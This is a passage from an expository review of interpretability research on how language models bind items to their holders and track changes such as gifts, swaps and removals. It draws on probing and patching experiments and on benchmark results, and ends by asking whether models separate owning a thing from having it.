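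The IDs also carry over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in texts about three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%). They then added IDs estimated from other kinds of text. IDs from texts about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%. IDs from texts that first list all the people and then all the countries raised it to 87%, about the same as the task's own IDs (88%). IDs from short biographies, where the attribute is several tokens long, raised it to only 47%.

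Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large model they tried in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and that the swaps worked better in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model bound things in a different way.

### Order of mention

By the time the model reaches the question, an ID no longer depends on where the tokens are in the text. Transformers encode each token's position, and Feng and Steinhardt edited this information to make the two people, or the two countries, swap positions. The model's pairings hardly changed.

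How a language model ties a thing to its holder depends on the order in which the text introduced the pairs. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama-2-7B texts about the contents of seven boxes. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the model's vectors for the box named in the question and looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes' positions along one of these directions followed their order of mention. Moving the vector for Box Z one step along that direction changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer to "map".

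A box's rank in a list and its distance from the start usually increase together. Dai and colleagues separated them by adding padding, such as a string of "ah"s or a repeated sentence about one box, which moved a box further along without changing its rank. They concluded that the direction encodes rank and not distance.

The method also worked on sentences closer to a sale, such as "The bean is sold by Person Alex, the pie is sold by Person John", with the question "Person Alex is selling the". But it worked on "moved by" and "pushed by" too, so the result is little evidence about selling in particular.

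### How the model fetches the item

A tag is useful only if some part of the model reads it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced this reading step in Llama-7B, an older and weaker model. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with a prompt such as "Box F contains the". They worked backwards from the answer using path patching, the method Wang and colleagues had used on GPT-2 small, and found 72 attention heads in four groups.

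| Where the heads act | Name | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The box's label in the list | Structure readers | Information about the clause around the label |
| The box's label in the question | Position detectors | Where the item stands in the list |
| The last token | Position transmitters | The same position, now at the last token |
| The last token | Value fetchers | The item itself, copied from its own token |

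When the output of every head except these 72 was replaced by its average, the model still answered correctly 66% of the time, as often as it did with all its heads intact. When random sets of 72 heads were kept instead, it almost never answered correctly. The role of the structure readers is the least certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from where those heads attend.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the heads pass on an item's position, or whether its name, such as "apple", travels from the list to the label in the question and from there to the end. They used pairs of texts with different contents. One text puts a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and asks about Box X. The other puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and asks about Box C. They took the output of selected heads from the second text and inserted it while the model processed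 the first. The model should then answer "computer" if those heads carry the item's name, or "cross", the third item in the first text, if they carry its position. The position heads mainly led the model to answer "cross", and about 70% of the heads in each of the two position groups carried the position. The item's name stays at its own token until the value fetchers copy it in the last step.

The same heads do this in three further-trained versions of the model. Two versions trained on arithmetic scored 82% on the box task, which is unrelated to arithmetic. Inserting the output of their value fetchers into the original Llama-7B raised its accuracy to theirs. The arithmetic training therefore seems to have improved an existing mechanism, especially its final step.

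### Pointers and addresses

A model reads about Mary and Tom before any question arrives, and the question may concern the bike, the lamp or neither. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general solution called the lookback. The model copies a tag to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to the information that may be needed later, and the other, the pointer, goes to the token where that information would be used. Attention gives a high score where the pointer and address match, and copies the information stored beside the address. Multiplying the third numbers in the toy model is a crude version of this match.

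Their stories link three things instead of two. In a busy restaurant, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the answer takes shape in five stages:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for the characters and containers hold order tags, such as "first character" and "first container".
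2. In layers 33 to 38, each drink's vector holds copies of the tags of its character and container, along with a tag of its own, such as "first drink".
3. By layer 34, the last token has the tags of the character and container named in the question. Attention matches them with the copies stored at the right drink and brings back that drink's tag.
4. In layers 34 to 52, the last token carries the drink's tag but not yet the drink.
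5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this tag to find the drink and copies its name.

The best evidence that the model can identify a drink by its order in the story comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They used one story that mentions beer first and coffee second, where the right answer is "coffee". They paired it with another in which the characters and containers come in the opposite order and the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then moved the last token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the drink's name. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The vector evidently contained something like "first drink", which the model matched to beer in the coffee story.

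If the model were only matching patterns, linking "Carla" and "coffee" because the words are close together, there would be no reason to expect "beer". The test used 80 stories, all of which the model had already answered correctly, so it explains how the model succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. Prakash and colleagues obtained similar results with Qwen2.5-14B and with Llama-3.1-405B, which is far larger than most models in this kind of research.

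### Where position fails

Twenty drinks are harder to keep in order than two. In two of the three examples that Dai and colleagues printed, their steps skipped the fourth of seven items, the middle one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied this weakness with lists of up to twenty pairs or triples, and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item.

They separated the three with pairs of texts that list who loves which food or drink and end with a question:

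| Text | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

As before, they moved the last token's vector from the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The model's answer then depends on what that vector contains.

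| Mechanism | What the vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann", the name in the question | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

With twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others were items one or two places away from the one it indicated. If twenty people each had one item, a model that relied on position alone would often attribute the tenth person's lamp to a neighbour in the list.

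The lexical mechanism avoids this by using the name itself. It retrieves the item whose vector contains "Ann", which works only if "Ann" comes before the item, because these models cannot attend to later tokens. It fails for "Mary has the bike. Tom has the lamp. Who has the lamp?" because the vector for "Tom" cannot contain "lamp", which comes later.

The reflexive mechanism gets around the problem in two stages. First, the vector for "lamp" in the list stores a pointer to "Tom". Then, when "lamp" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer from the earlier "lamp" and uses it to find "Tom". Consistent with this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its clause, and more on the lexical one when it came last.

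Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the "pointer to pie" is just the answer "pie", already retrieved. They changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, which the first text does not mention. Moving the vector at the same layer no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as one would expect of a pointer with nothing to point to. Moving it one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so the model can name a food that is missing from the text.

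Blocking attention links supported the two-stage account. In layers 8 to 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the researchers stopped the repeated word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6% on questions that need the reflexive mechanism. On questions the lexical mechanism can handle, the model was still right 90% of the time even when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed people or things.

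Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote the three mechanisms as one formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate. The positional term is a bell curve that spreads over several neighbouring groups and is widest in the middle of the list. Each pair of square brackets equals 1 for one group and 0 for all others. With fitted weights, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the probabilities that Gemma-2-2b gave to the possible answers. A formula that used only position, with no spread, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for one that treated all groups as equally likely. The 0.95 comes from one small model and one task, about who played which music on which instrument,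 and it measures how closely the formula matches the model's probabilities, not how often the model is right.

The general pattern is better supported. It appeared on two tasks in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and on all ten tasks in two of the smaller models. None of the tasks is about ownership. The closest ones are about where people put things or which box an item is in.

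In ordinary text the three mechanisms agree, since Tim, the fourth pair and the pointer to tea all lead to "tea". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two mechanisms indicate the same answer, Gemma-2-2b consistently gave it. Imprecise positional information therefore need not cause errors in normal use, though it may in long texts. With up to 500 tokens of filler between groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became even less precise, with hardly any positional information left for most of the first half of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

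These results revise the earlier account but don't overturn it. Position is one of several kinds of information the model can move to the last token, and sometimes it moves the name in the question too. But under all three mechanisms, the answer itself stays where it is until the model retrieves it.

### Reading whole statements

If bound tokens have matching tags, a probe could use the tags to read complete statements from a model. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes such a probe for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The paper's texts give the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

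The first component is a set of simple probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. The country probe has a direction for every country and outputs the country whose direction best fits a token's vector, or nothing if none fits well enough. The probes can find the two names and two countries in "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", but not who lives where.

To find the pairs, Feng and colleagues needed the part of the vector space that holds the tags, the binding subspace. They located it by erasing the tags and looking for ways to put them back:

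1. Move the tags of Alice and Bob to the midpoint between them, and do the same for Laos and Peru. The model can now only guess who lives where, so it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5.
2. Push the two names' vectors apart along some direction $x$, and the two countries' vectors along some direction $y$.
3. Measure the probability of the right answer again, and call it $F(x, y)$. It rises above 0.5 only if $x$ and $y$ work as partner tags.

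Trying every pair of directions would take forever. Feng and colleagues instead calculated how $F$ responds to tiny changes in $x$ and $y$ together, which gives a table of numbers:

$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

The strongest directions in this table make up the binding subspace. For each country, occupation or food, the tool picks the name whose vector matches best within that subspace and returns a statement such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). The subspace came from texts with two people, but it also worked for texts with three.

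The probes were built using only simple template sentences, then tested on short stories containing the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the number of true statements a probe found, divided by the number of distinct statements that were either true or returned by the probe. A probe that finds five of six true statements and adds a false one scores 5/7, or about 0.71. On the stories and translations, the probes scored within 10% of prompting for the same facts, so their absolute accuracy depends on how well prompting did. Still, a probe that had learned only the wording of the templates would have failed on the Spanish stories.

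Feng and colleagues also tested cases in which the model's answers contradicted the text, because of a gender stereotype or because someone had tampered with the model or its input. The probes recovered statements that were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. At least some of these errors therefore seem to arise after the model has bound the facts correctly. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a probe might still recover who has the lamp when the model answers incorrectly.

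However, the tool infers the relation from the kind of attribute, rather than reading the relation itself. It returns LivesIn because Laos is a country and WorksAs because "nurse" is an occupation. This works because each kind of attribute occurs in only one relation. But Mary can own, borrow, repair or want a bike. Given "Mary borrowed the bike", a probe of this design could report that Mary and the bike are linked, but not how.

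### What the tag leaves out

Binding IDs are much stronger evidence against the pattern-matching account than a correct answer about Tom's lamp. If a model relied on memorised associations between particular names and things, researchers could not estimate a common signal from some texts and use it to reverse the pairing in others. The "beer" result strengthens the case, because researchers used the mechanism to predict a wrong answer and the model gave it. Binding IDs therefore meet Beckmann and Queloz's standard for representing which thing goes with which holder.

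Order of mention is a surface feature, but it only determines which tag a pair gets. Once the model has assigned the tags, it can use them to answer questions worded differently from the text, whatever the names and things are. In nearly all of these texts, though, each pair has a clause to itself, so the model can find the pairs without understanding the sentences. The experiments therefore reveal little about how a model decides what belongs together when the grammar is harder.

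The larger gap is that a tag does not express possession. IDs that Feng and Steinhardt took from texts about coloured shapes also worked for people and countries, so whatever the two kinds of ID share cannot mean "lives in", let alone "owns". Similarly, a cloakroom ticket matches a coat to the person who handed it in, but doesn't record whether that person owns, borrowed or stole it. A model would probably bind Mary to the bike in the same way if it read "Mary hates the bike". To answer questions about ownership, it must also store the relation, and none of these experiments looked for where it does so.

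The tags also don't show who gave and who received. An order tag such as "first person" marks the giver in "Mary sold Tom the bike" but the recipient in "Tom bought the bike from Mary". To distinguish the two roles, the model would have to combine the tags with something like the role codes that Zhang and McCoy looked for.

A swap intervention could test this on "Mary sold Tom the bike. Anna sold Paul the car." Researchers could exchange the tags of the bike and the car. If one tag covers everyone in a sentence, the model should then answer that Paul bought the bike and Anna sold it. In a separate test, they could exchange only the tags of Tom and Paul. If the model binds the recipient to the item separately, it should answer that Paul bought the bike but Mary still sold it.

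Even then, the tags would describe a single moment. If Mary and Tom later trade the bike for the lamp, the model must either change the tags or read the old ones differently. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) examines which of the two happens in Gemma and Llama models when boxes swap their contents.

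## What happens inside when a thing changes hands

Suppose a text reads "Mary has the bike. Tom has the lamp. Mary gave Tom the bike." The gift makes the first sentence out of date. But in most current language models, later text cannot change the vectors computed for earlier text, so the first sentence's vectors still contain the tag that binds the bike to Mary.

The state update therefore has to happen somewhere else. The model could work out the new situation while reading about the gift and store it in that sentence's vectors as a running record for later tokens to use. Or it could combine the old and new sentences only when a question about the bike arrives. A running record would help with whatever comes next, whether someone asks who has the bike or Anna wants to borrow it. Without one, the model has to find all the relevant events and apply them in the right order during a single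 pass through its layers.

### Beakers that a later sentence empties

The first internal evidence of state updates came from models without this restriction. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied BART and T5, two older models that each have an encoder, which reads a text, and a decoder, which writes the continuation. Attention heads in the encoder can read later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the vector for an early mention of something can reflect what happens to it afterwards.

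The main texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. After the encoder had read the whole text, a linear probe predicted a beaker's final contents from the encoder's representation of the phrase that first described it, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". The probe was right about 75% of the time in both models. A probe on an untrained network scored 64.9%, and assuming that nothing had changed scored 62.7%.

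Li, Nye and Andreas also altered these vectors. They took two texts with the same opening. The first beaker was later emptied in the first text, and the second beaker in the second. They replaced the first text's vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If the vectors encode the state of the beakers, this combination should represent two empty beakers, even though no real text had produced it. T5 continued with an instruction that made sense for two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, up from at most 37.9% without the replacement. For BART, the figure rose from at most 20.4% to 57.7%. The experiment would be pointless in a left-to-right model because identical openings produce identical vectors, so swapping them would change nothing.

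Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, sorted the cases and showed that the probe's 75% accuracy was weak evidence of tracking. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers still had their original contents. Many others ended up empty, which a probe can often predict from a single instruction to drain them. These two easy kinds of case made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them but only 3.1% of the rest.

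The transplant is stronger evidence because it changed what the models wrote. But it involved only emptied beakers, so although it shows that the encoder marks a beaker as empty and the decoder uses that mark, it doesn't show that either model computes what a beaker contains after several pourings.

### Seven boxes and twelve operations

Kim and Schuster designed a stricter task, which most later studies have used in some form. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve operations, each of which puts an item into a box, removes one or moves one to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The items are random, so knowing where people usually keep things doesn't help. No operation empties a whole box, so no single word reveals the answer. Moving an apple from Box 0 to Box 1 has the same form as a gift, because has(Box 0, apple)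 becomes false and has(Box 1, apple) becomes true.

A model can answer correctly about an untouched box by copying from the opening sentence. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore reports accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box in question. A 2023 study found that GPT-3, despite its 175 billion parameters, failed at anything beyond copying. Only the GPT-3.5 models, which had also been trained on large amounts of code, could follow the changes. The 2024 paper confirmed that training on code helps. One plausible reason is that programs constantly assign new values to existing variables.

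### Waiting for the question

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a running record inside models that can do the task at least in part. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-70B and, for most analyses, CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model with extra training on code. Their probes read the vector at the last token before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

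Global probes predicted where each item was, regardless of which box the question concerned. For items mentioned in the text, they were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Local probes predicted only whether an item was in the box in question, and they were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other probes could identify which items the text had mentioned. At the last token, then, the model represents the contents of one box and has some record of the other items mentioned, but not of which boxes they are in.

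The last token may be the wrong place to look for a running record, because by then the model has read which box matters. Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop after the last operation, where a complete record could be stored, but the probes did worse there than at the last token. They also could not read a box's updated contents from the phrase describing the operation that changed it. Linear probes can miss information stored in other formats, but these results make a simple running record unlikely in CodeLlama-13B.

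The probes found no sign that the model replays the events in order at the last token, handling one operation in an early layer and the next in a later one. If it did, the contents after the first operation should be readable in earlier layers than the contents after the second. Earlier contents were instead readable in roughly the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately, as one would expect if the model gathers all the relevant events at once.

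### Putting, removing and moving

A model processes putting something into a box much like a statement that it was there from the start. Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads and found the same four stages that Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues had found for boxes whose contents never change. The heads that link an item to its box are mostly different for "Put the watch into Box 1" and "the peach is in Box 1", but their functions are interchangeable. Both sets of heads pass on an item's place in the text in the same way, so the model can treat the new item as one more entry in the list.

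Removal is harder to study, because success means that the model leaves a word out. Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for each item with and without a removal sentence in the text. Most items scored higher with the removal sentence, apparently because the model raised the scores of mentioned items in general. The removed item gained less than the others and so fell in the ranking. Surprisingly, it also fell when the question was about a different box from the one in the removal sentence.

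They then looked for an internal signal that an item had been removed from a box. Probes found it at two places in the removal sentence, the item's token and the box's number. Erasing the signal at the item's token, in early layers, made the model list the item again, but erasing it at the box's number had no effect on the removed item. The model therefore uses the signal at the item's token but apparently not the one at the box's number.

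The model therefore relies on a tag on the item itself, meaning roughly "this is gone", which suppresses the item whichever box the question is about. The signal at the box's number would be better because it could limit the removal to one box, but it fades as more operations follow, while the signal at the item stays strong. Tang and colleagues do not know why the models rely on the signal at the item, and they tried but failed to trace how the tag lowers an item's score.

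To move an item, the model combines the two operations, tagging the item as removed and linking it to its new box. But a tag that suppresses the apple everywhere should also suppress it in the new box. Presumably the new link outweighs the tag there, but the experiments do not show how. This problem is central to gifts, because "Mary gave Tom the bike" requires the model to stop linking the bike to Mary while linking it to Tom.

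### Failures that the removal tag predicts

In the original task, a tag that applies everywhere causes no errors, because no two boxes hold the same kind of item and removed items do not return. Tang and colleagues identified three situations in which the tag should cause errors and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the item.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
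|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names a box without the item | The hat is in Box 3. Someone says to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of item | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The one in Box 0 goes. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The item comes back | The peach leaves Box 1 and later goes into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the least convincing case, because a person who read an instruction to remove a hat from a box that holds no hat might assume that the writer had mixed up the boxes and meant Box 3. A similar assumption can't explain the case of the two pills, where the instruction makes sense and the second pill clearly stays where it is.

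Erasing the tag at the item's token repaired many of the errors, which links them to the mechanism. With the best choice of layer, the missing pill reappeared in about three quarters of the failed cases in both models. The repair worked in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures with the returning peach, probably because the model must also work out that the peach came back after it left. (Llama-3.1-70B failed so rarely there that its repair rate means little.)

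These errors support the pattern-matching account, at least for removal. Removed things are usually gone, and the models apply this pattern even where it doesn't hold. The larger model's near-perfect score on the returning peach suggests that the weakness shrinks with scale, although the 27% for the pills shows that it had not disappeared. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested without examples or written reasoning.

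### Redirecting the question after a swap

A removal tag needs an item to attach to, and a sentence about an exchange may not name any. In Oh and Demberg's texts, Boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and the text then tells the model to swap the items of Box S and Box R. A running record would now link Box R to the sock. The alternative is to leave the original binding tags alone and redirect the question. Suppose the pairs have the tags 0, 1 and 2, and write $\rho(k)$ for the tag to which the model redirects a question about the box with tag $k$. After a swap between pairs $i$ and $j$,

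$$\rho(i)=j, \qquad \rho(j)=i, \qquad \rho(k)=k \ \text{ for every other pair}$$

Box R has tag 0, which the swap redirects to tag 1, the sock's tag. The model doesn't have to represent explicitly that Box R contains the sock until someone asks.

Patching in Gemma-2-9B supported this account. Information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. If the model had built an updated record at the swap, information about the sock should have passed through that sentence too. Patching the full stop after the swap mainly affected the box in question. It would have affected the whole arrangement if the model had stored a complete record there. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, but this is less informative because the model has to produce its answer there under either account.

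Oh and Demberg then searched for the heads responsible. When they kept only 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads active and replaced the others' outputs with their averages, the model still picked the right item 89% of the time. The full model was always right, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing among three items would give. Small sets of heads also kept most or all of the full model's accuracy in Gemma-3-12B (91%, against 100% for the full model), Llama-3.1-8B (84% against 99%) and Llama-3.2-3B (71% for both).

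One group of heads appears to do the redirecting. When the researchers made these heads attend as they would in a text with the boxes in the opposite order, the rabbit's score rose by 6.79. When they instead copied the attention pattern from a text with the same order but new items, the new item's score rose by only 0.26. So the heads carry an address rather than the item stored there, as in the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues described.

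How these heads match tags is less certain than the general strategy, because the results differ between models. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the tag that the heads search for switched their attention to the other pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the stored tags as well mostly cancelled the effect. In Gemma-3-12B, the same change to the search tag switched attention in only 4% of cases, less often than a random change did. In the Llama models, the two changes did not cancel.

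### Signs of a running record

Both studies conclude that models work out the outcome only when they reach the question, but neither tested more than a few models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports a result from a newer model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, that points partly the other way. The model read about objects that changed places in two successive swaps. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's vectors at the second swap, from layer 8 upwards, with those from a history that had a different first swap.

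After this edit, the model gave the location from the other history in 28% to 59% of cases, depending on the set-up, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. Its answers about the first swap were still correct every time. The edit would not be expected to have this effect if the vectors at the second swap described only that swap. They seem to also carry some of the result of the first, as a running record would. The effect is modest, and the ranges for the real and control edits overlap.

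The difference could come from the model, the task or the method. When a swap doesn't name the items, the model has to combine events, while "Remove the jar from Box 2" contains everything it needs. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the items makes a running record less useful. A transplant can also reveal information that a linear probe misses. Nobody has run both tests on the same model and texts.

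### Networks trained to follow swaps

Transformers can learn to combine events in an orderly way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models, mostly a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, on sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the new order after every step, so their training rewarded having the current state ready at all times, unlike training on ordinary text.

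Even so, the researchers found no sign that the models worked through the steps one by one. Many of the models used a method that combines neighbouring events first. Suppose Mary has a bike, Tom a lamp and Anna a car, and four swaps follow:

1. Mary and Tom swap.
2. Tom and Anna swap.
3. Mary and Tom swap again.
4. Tom and Anna swap again.

The first two swaps together send Mary's item to Anna, Tom's to Mary and Anna's to Tom. The last two do exactly the same. A model can work out both combined rules in one layer, without knowing who has what, and join them in the next. The bike goes from Mary to Anna and then from Anna to Tom. In symbols, for events $a_1$ to $a_4$,

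$$a_1a_2a_3a_4=(a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

Each layer doubles the number of events that a single vector can summarise, so seven layers are enough for 100 events. Probing and patching results both matched this pattern. With each additional layer, probes could decode the final order for sequences about twice as long.

Other models added a shortcut. Their early layers computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and they used the doubling method for the rest. These models generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Even the order of the training examples could affect which method a model learned, although pre-trained Pythia models tended towards the doubling method without the shortcut.

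Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either method on natural language, and the results from CodeLlama-13B suggest they may not. An ordinary chain of sales rarely requires either one. If Mary sells the bike to Tom, Tom sells it to Anna and Anna sells it to Paul, the owner is the last person to receive it. A model can identify Paul as the owner without representing that Tom or Anna owned the bike, as long as each sentence names the bike and its recipient. It has to combine events only when the text is less explicit, as in "Mary and Tom swapped what they had".

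### Limited depth, and why writing helps

Some tracking problems are too long for any transformer that has to answer immediately. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a text can contain any number of events, and each event that depends on the result of the previous one adds work. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers is enough to follow arbitrarily many rearrangements of five objects. For three objects, a constant number of layers is enough in principle.

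A recurrent network, which updates a single internal state word by word, does not have this problem. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found that many newer designs that look recurrent but process text in parallel have the same limit as transformers. An extended version of one such design learned to combine rearrangements with a single layer, as a recurrent network can. It was still unclear whether such designs are practical for large language models.

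Some large models fail after two or three swaps, and this limit doesn't explain why. With the doubling method, a model with dozens of layers could in principle handle far more events than any realistic text contains. These failures must have other causes, such as what models learn from ordinary text and how reliably they apply it.

Written reasoning gets around the limit on depth. A model that writes "Tom now has the bike" puts the updated state into new tokens, so the next step only has to apply one more event. The length of the chain of events is then limited only by how much the model can write. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing also helps because signals such as the fading mark at the box's number only have to last from one step to the next. Writing also lets a model recheck the history. When Dai and Fan let Gemma-4-26B reason after transplanting the vectors, it went through the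 history again and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases.

### How well models keep track

The behavioural test closest to giving is in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025), where three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, respectively, and pairs of them swap what they hold. The table shows how often two models correctly said what one of the people held at the end, with 50 texts for each number of swaps.

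| Swaps | Llama 3 70B, no reasoning requested | Llama 3 70B, with written reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning requested | GPT-4o, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 58% | 72% | 94% | 98% |
| 3 | 38% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 32% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 24% | 62% | 100% | 100% |

A model that ignored every swap and answered from the opening would be right 30% to 40% of the time, so without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B had lost track by the third swap. In a similar task about people standing in line, GPT-4o's answers grew longer with the number of events even when nobody had asked for reasoning, so it was probably writing out the steps. Its perfect scores on the swaps therefore do not show that it can follow ten of them without written reasoning.

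Small models can track objects in stories surprisingly well. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short texts in which someone tidies a room, for example by putting a key in a basket and then moving it to a box. Volunteers with limited time chose the right location in 79.3% of cases. A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters did about as well when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost perfect. Replacing the objects' names with made-up words, or the objects with absurd ones such as a cathedral in a drawer, changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

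This rules out guesses based on where people usually keep keys. But nearly every move in these stories names both the object and its new place, so a model could find the key by picking the last container that the text links to it. It could find a bike's owner the same way, by picking the last buyer. This method doesn't require a record of earlier locations, which may be why much smaller models succeed here than on the box task.

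Dai and Fan tested 33 recent models with four objects and increasingly long histories of swaps. Thirteen of the models could run with or without written reasoning. Reasoning lengthened the history that twelve of them could follow, and the median factor across all thirteen was 4.6. When tracking broke down, models had lost the accumulated result of the swaps, but they could still report the last swap correctly and use a state that the researchers supplied.

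A current frontier model that reasons before it answers can therefore easily track a handful of gifts or sales. Models are weakest when they answer without reasoning first after several events that depend on each other, particularly when the text includes no summary of who has what.

### From boxes back to people

None of the studies of model internals involved giving or selling, and no published experiment appears to have looked inside a model as it reads about people passing something back and forth. The account of Mary and Tom below is therefore a prediction. A box that contains an apple is also comparable only to a person who possesses something, not to one who owns it, because boxes do not own their contents.

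"Mary gave Tom the book, and Tom gave it back" resembles the returning peach example. If Mary's gift puts a removal tag on "book", a model like CodeLlama-13B might leave the book out when asked what Mary has. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made the corresponding mistake, so a large current model should rarely make it either. The comparison is imperfect because the second clause names neither the book nor Mary, and the model has to work out what "it" refers to and who had it before. That could make the task harder, but "back" is a strong hint that the book ended up where it started.

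The removal tag makes the model less likely to name the item. If the tag is responsible, the model should make more errors on "What does Mary have?", where the answer is the book, than on "Who has the book?", where the answer is Mary. A model that failed to track the second gift should do badly on both questions. Researchers could then erase the tag at "book" and check whether the errors on the first question disappear.

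A better test for larger models would use two things of the same kind. For example, Mary and Anna each have a bike, Mary sells hers to Tom, and the model is asked what Anna has. Llama-3.1-70B lost track of the second pill in 27% of the texts about boxes, so a similar model might fail to say that Anna still has her bike. The error might be less likely here, because people may be easier for the model to keep apart than numbered boxes, and "her bike" links the item to its holder more closely than "the pill" does. If the error still occurred, it would show that the model had recorded that a bike was sold but not whose it was.

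## Whether models separate owning a thing from having it

The mechanisms in the box experiments, including the removal tag, all help a model determine where a thing is now. Rezaee and colleagues used people instead of boxes, but they too asked only what someone was holding after the swaps. Such a tracker records one holder for each item and replaces that holder whenever the item moves. It can follow a bike through any number of handovers, but it goes wrong on questions about what the holder may do with the bike.

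| Situation | Question | Answer if the holder counts as the owner | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary lends Tom the bike | May Tom sell it to Paul? | Yes | No |
| Tom steals the bike from Mary | Who should get it back if Tom loses it? | Tom | Mary |
| Mary sells Tom the bike but keeps it in her shed until Saturday | May Mary sell it to Anna on Friday? | Yes | No |
| Mary sells Anna the bike, and Anna lends it to Tom | Whose permission does Paul need to keep it? | Tom's | Anna's |
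| Tom finds the bike by the road | Is it Tom's now? | Yes | That depends on how it got there |

A tracker that updates ownership only when an object moves would not record the change of owner in the sale without delivery. When Anna lends the bike to Tom, its owner is neither the first nor the last person to hold it.

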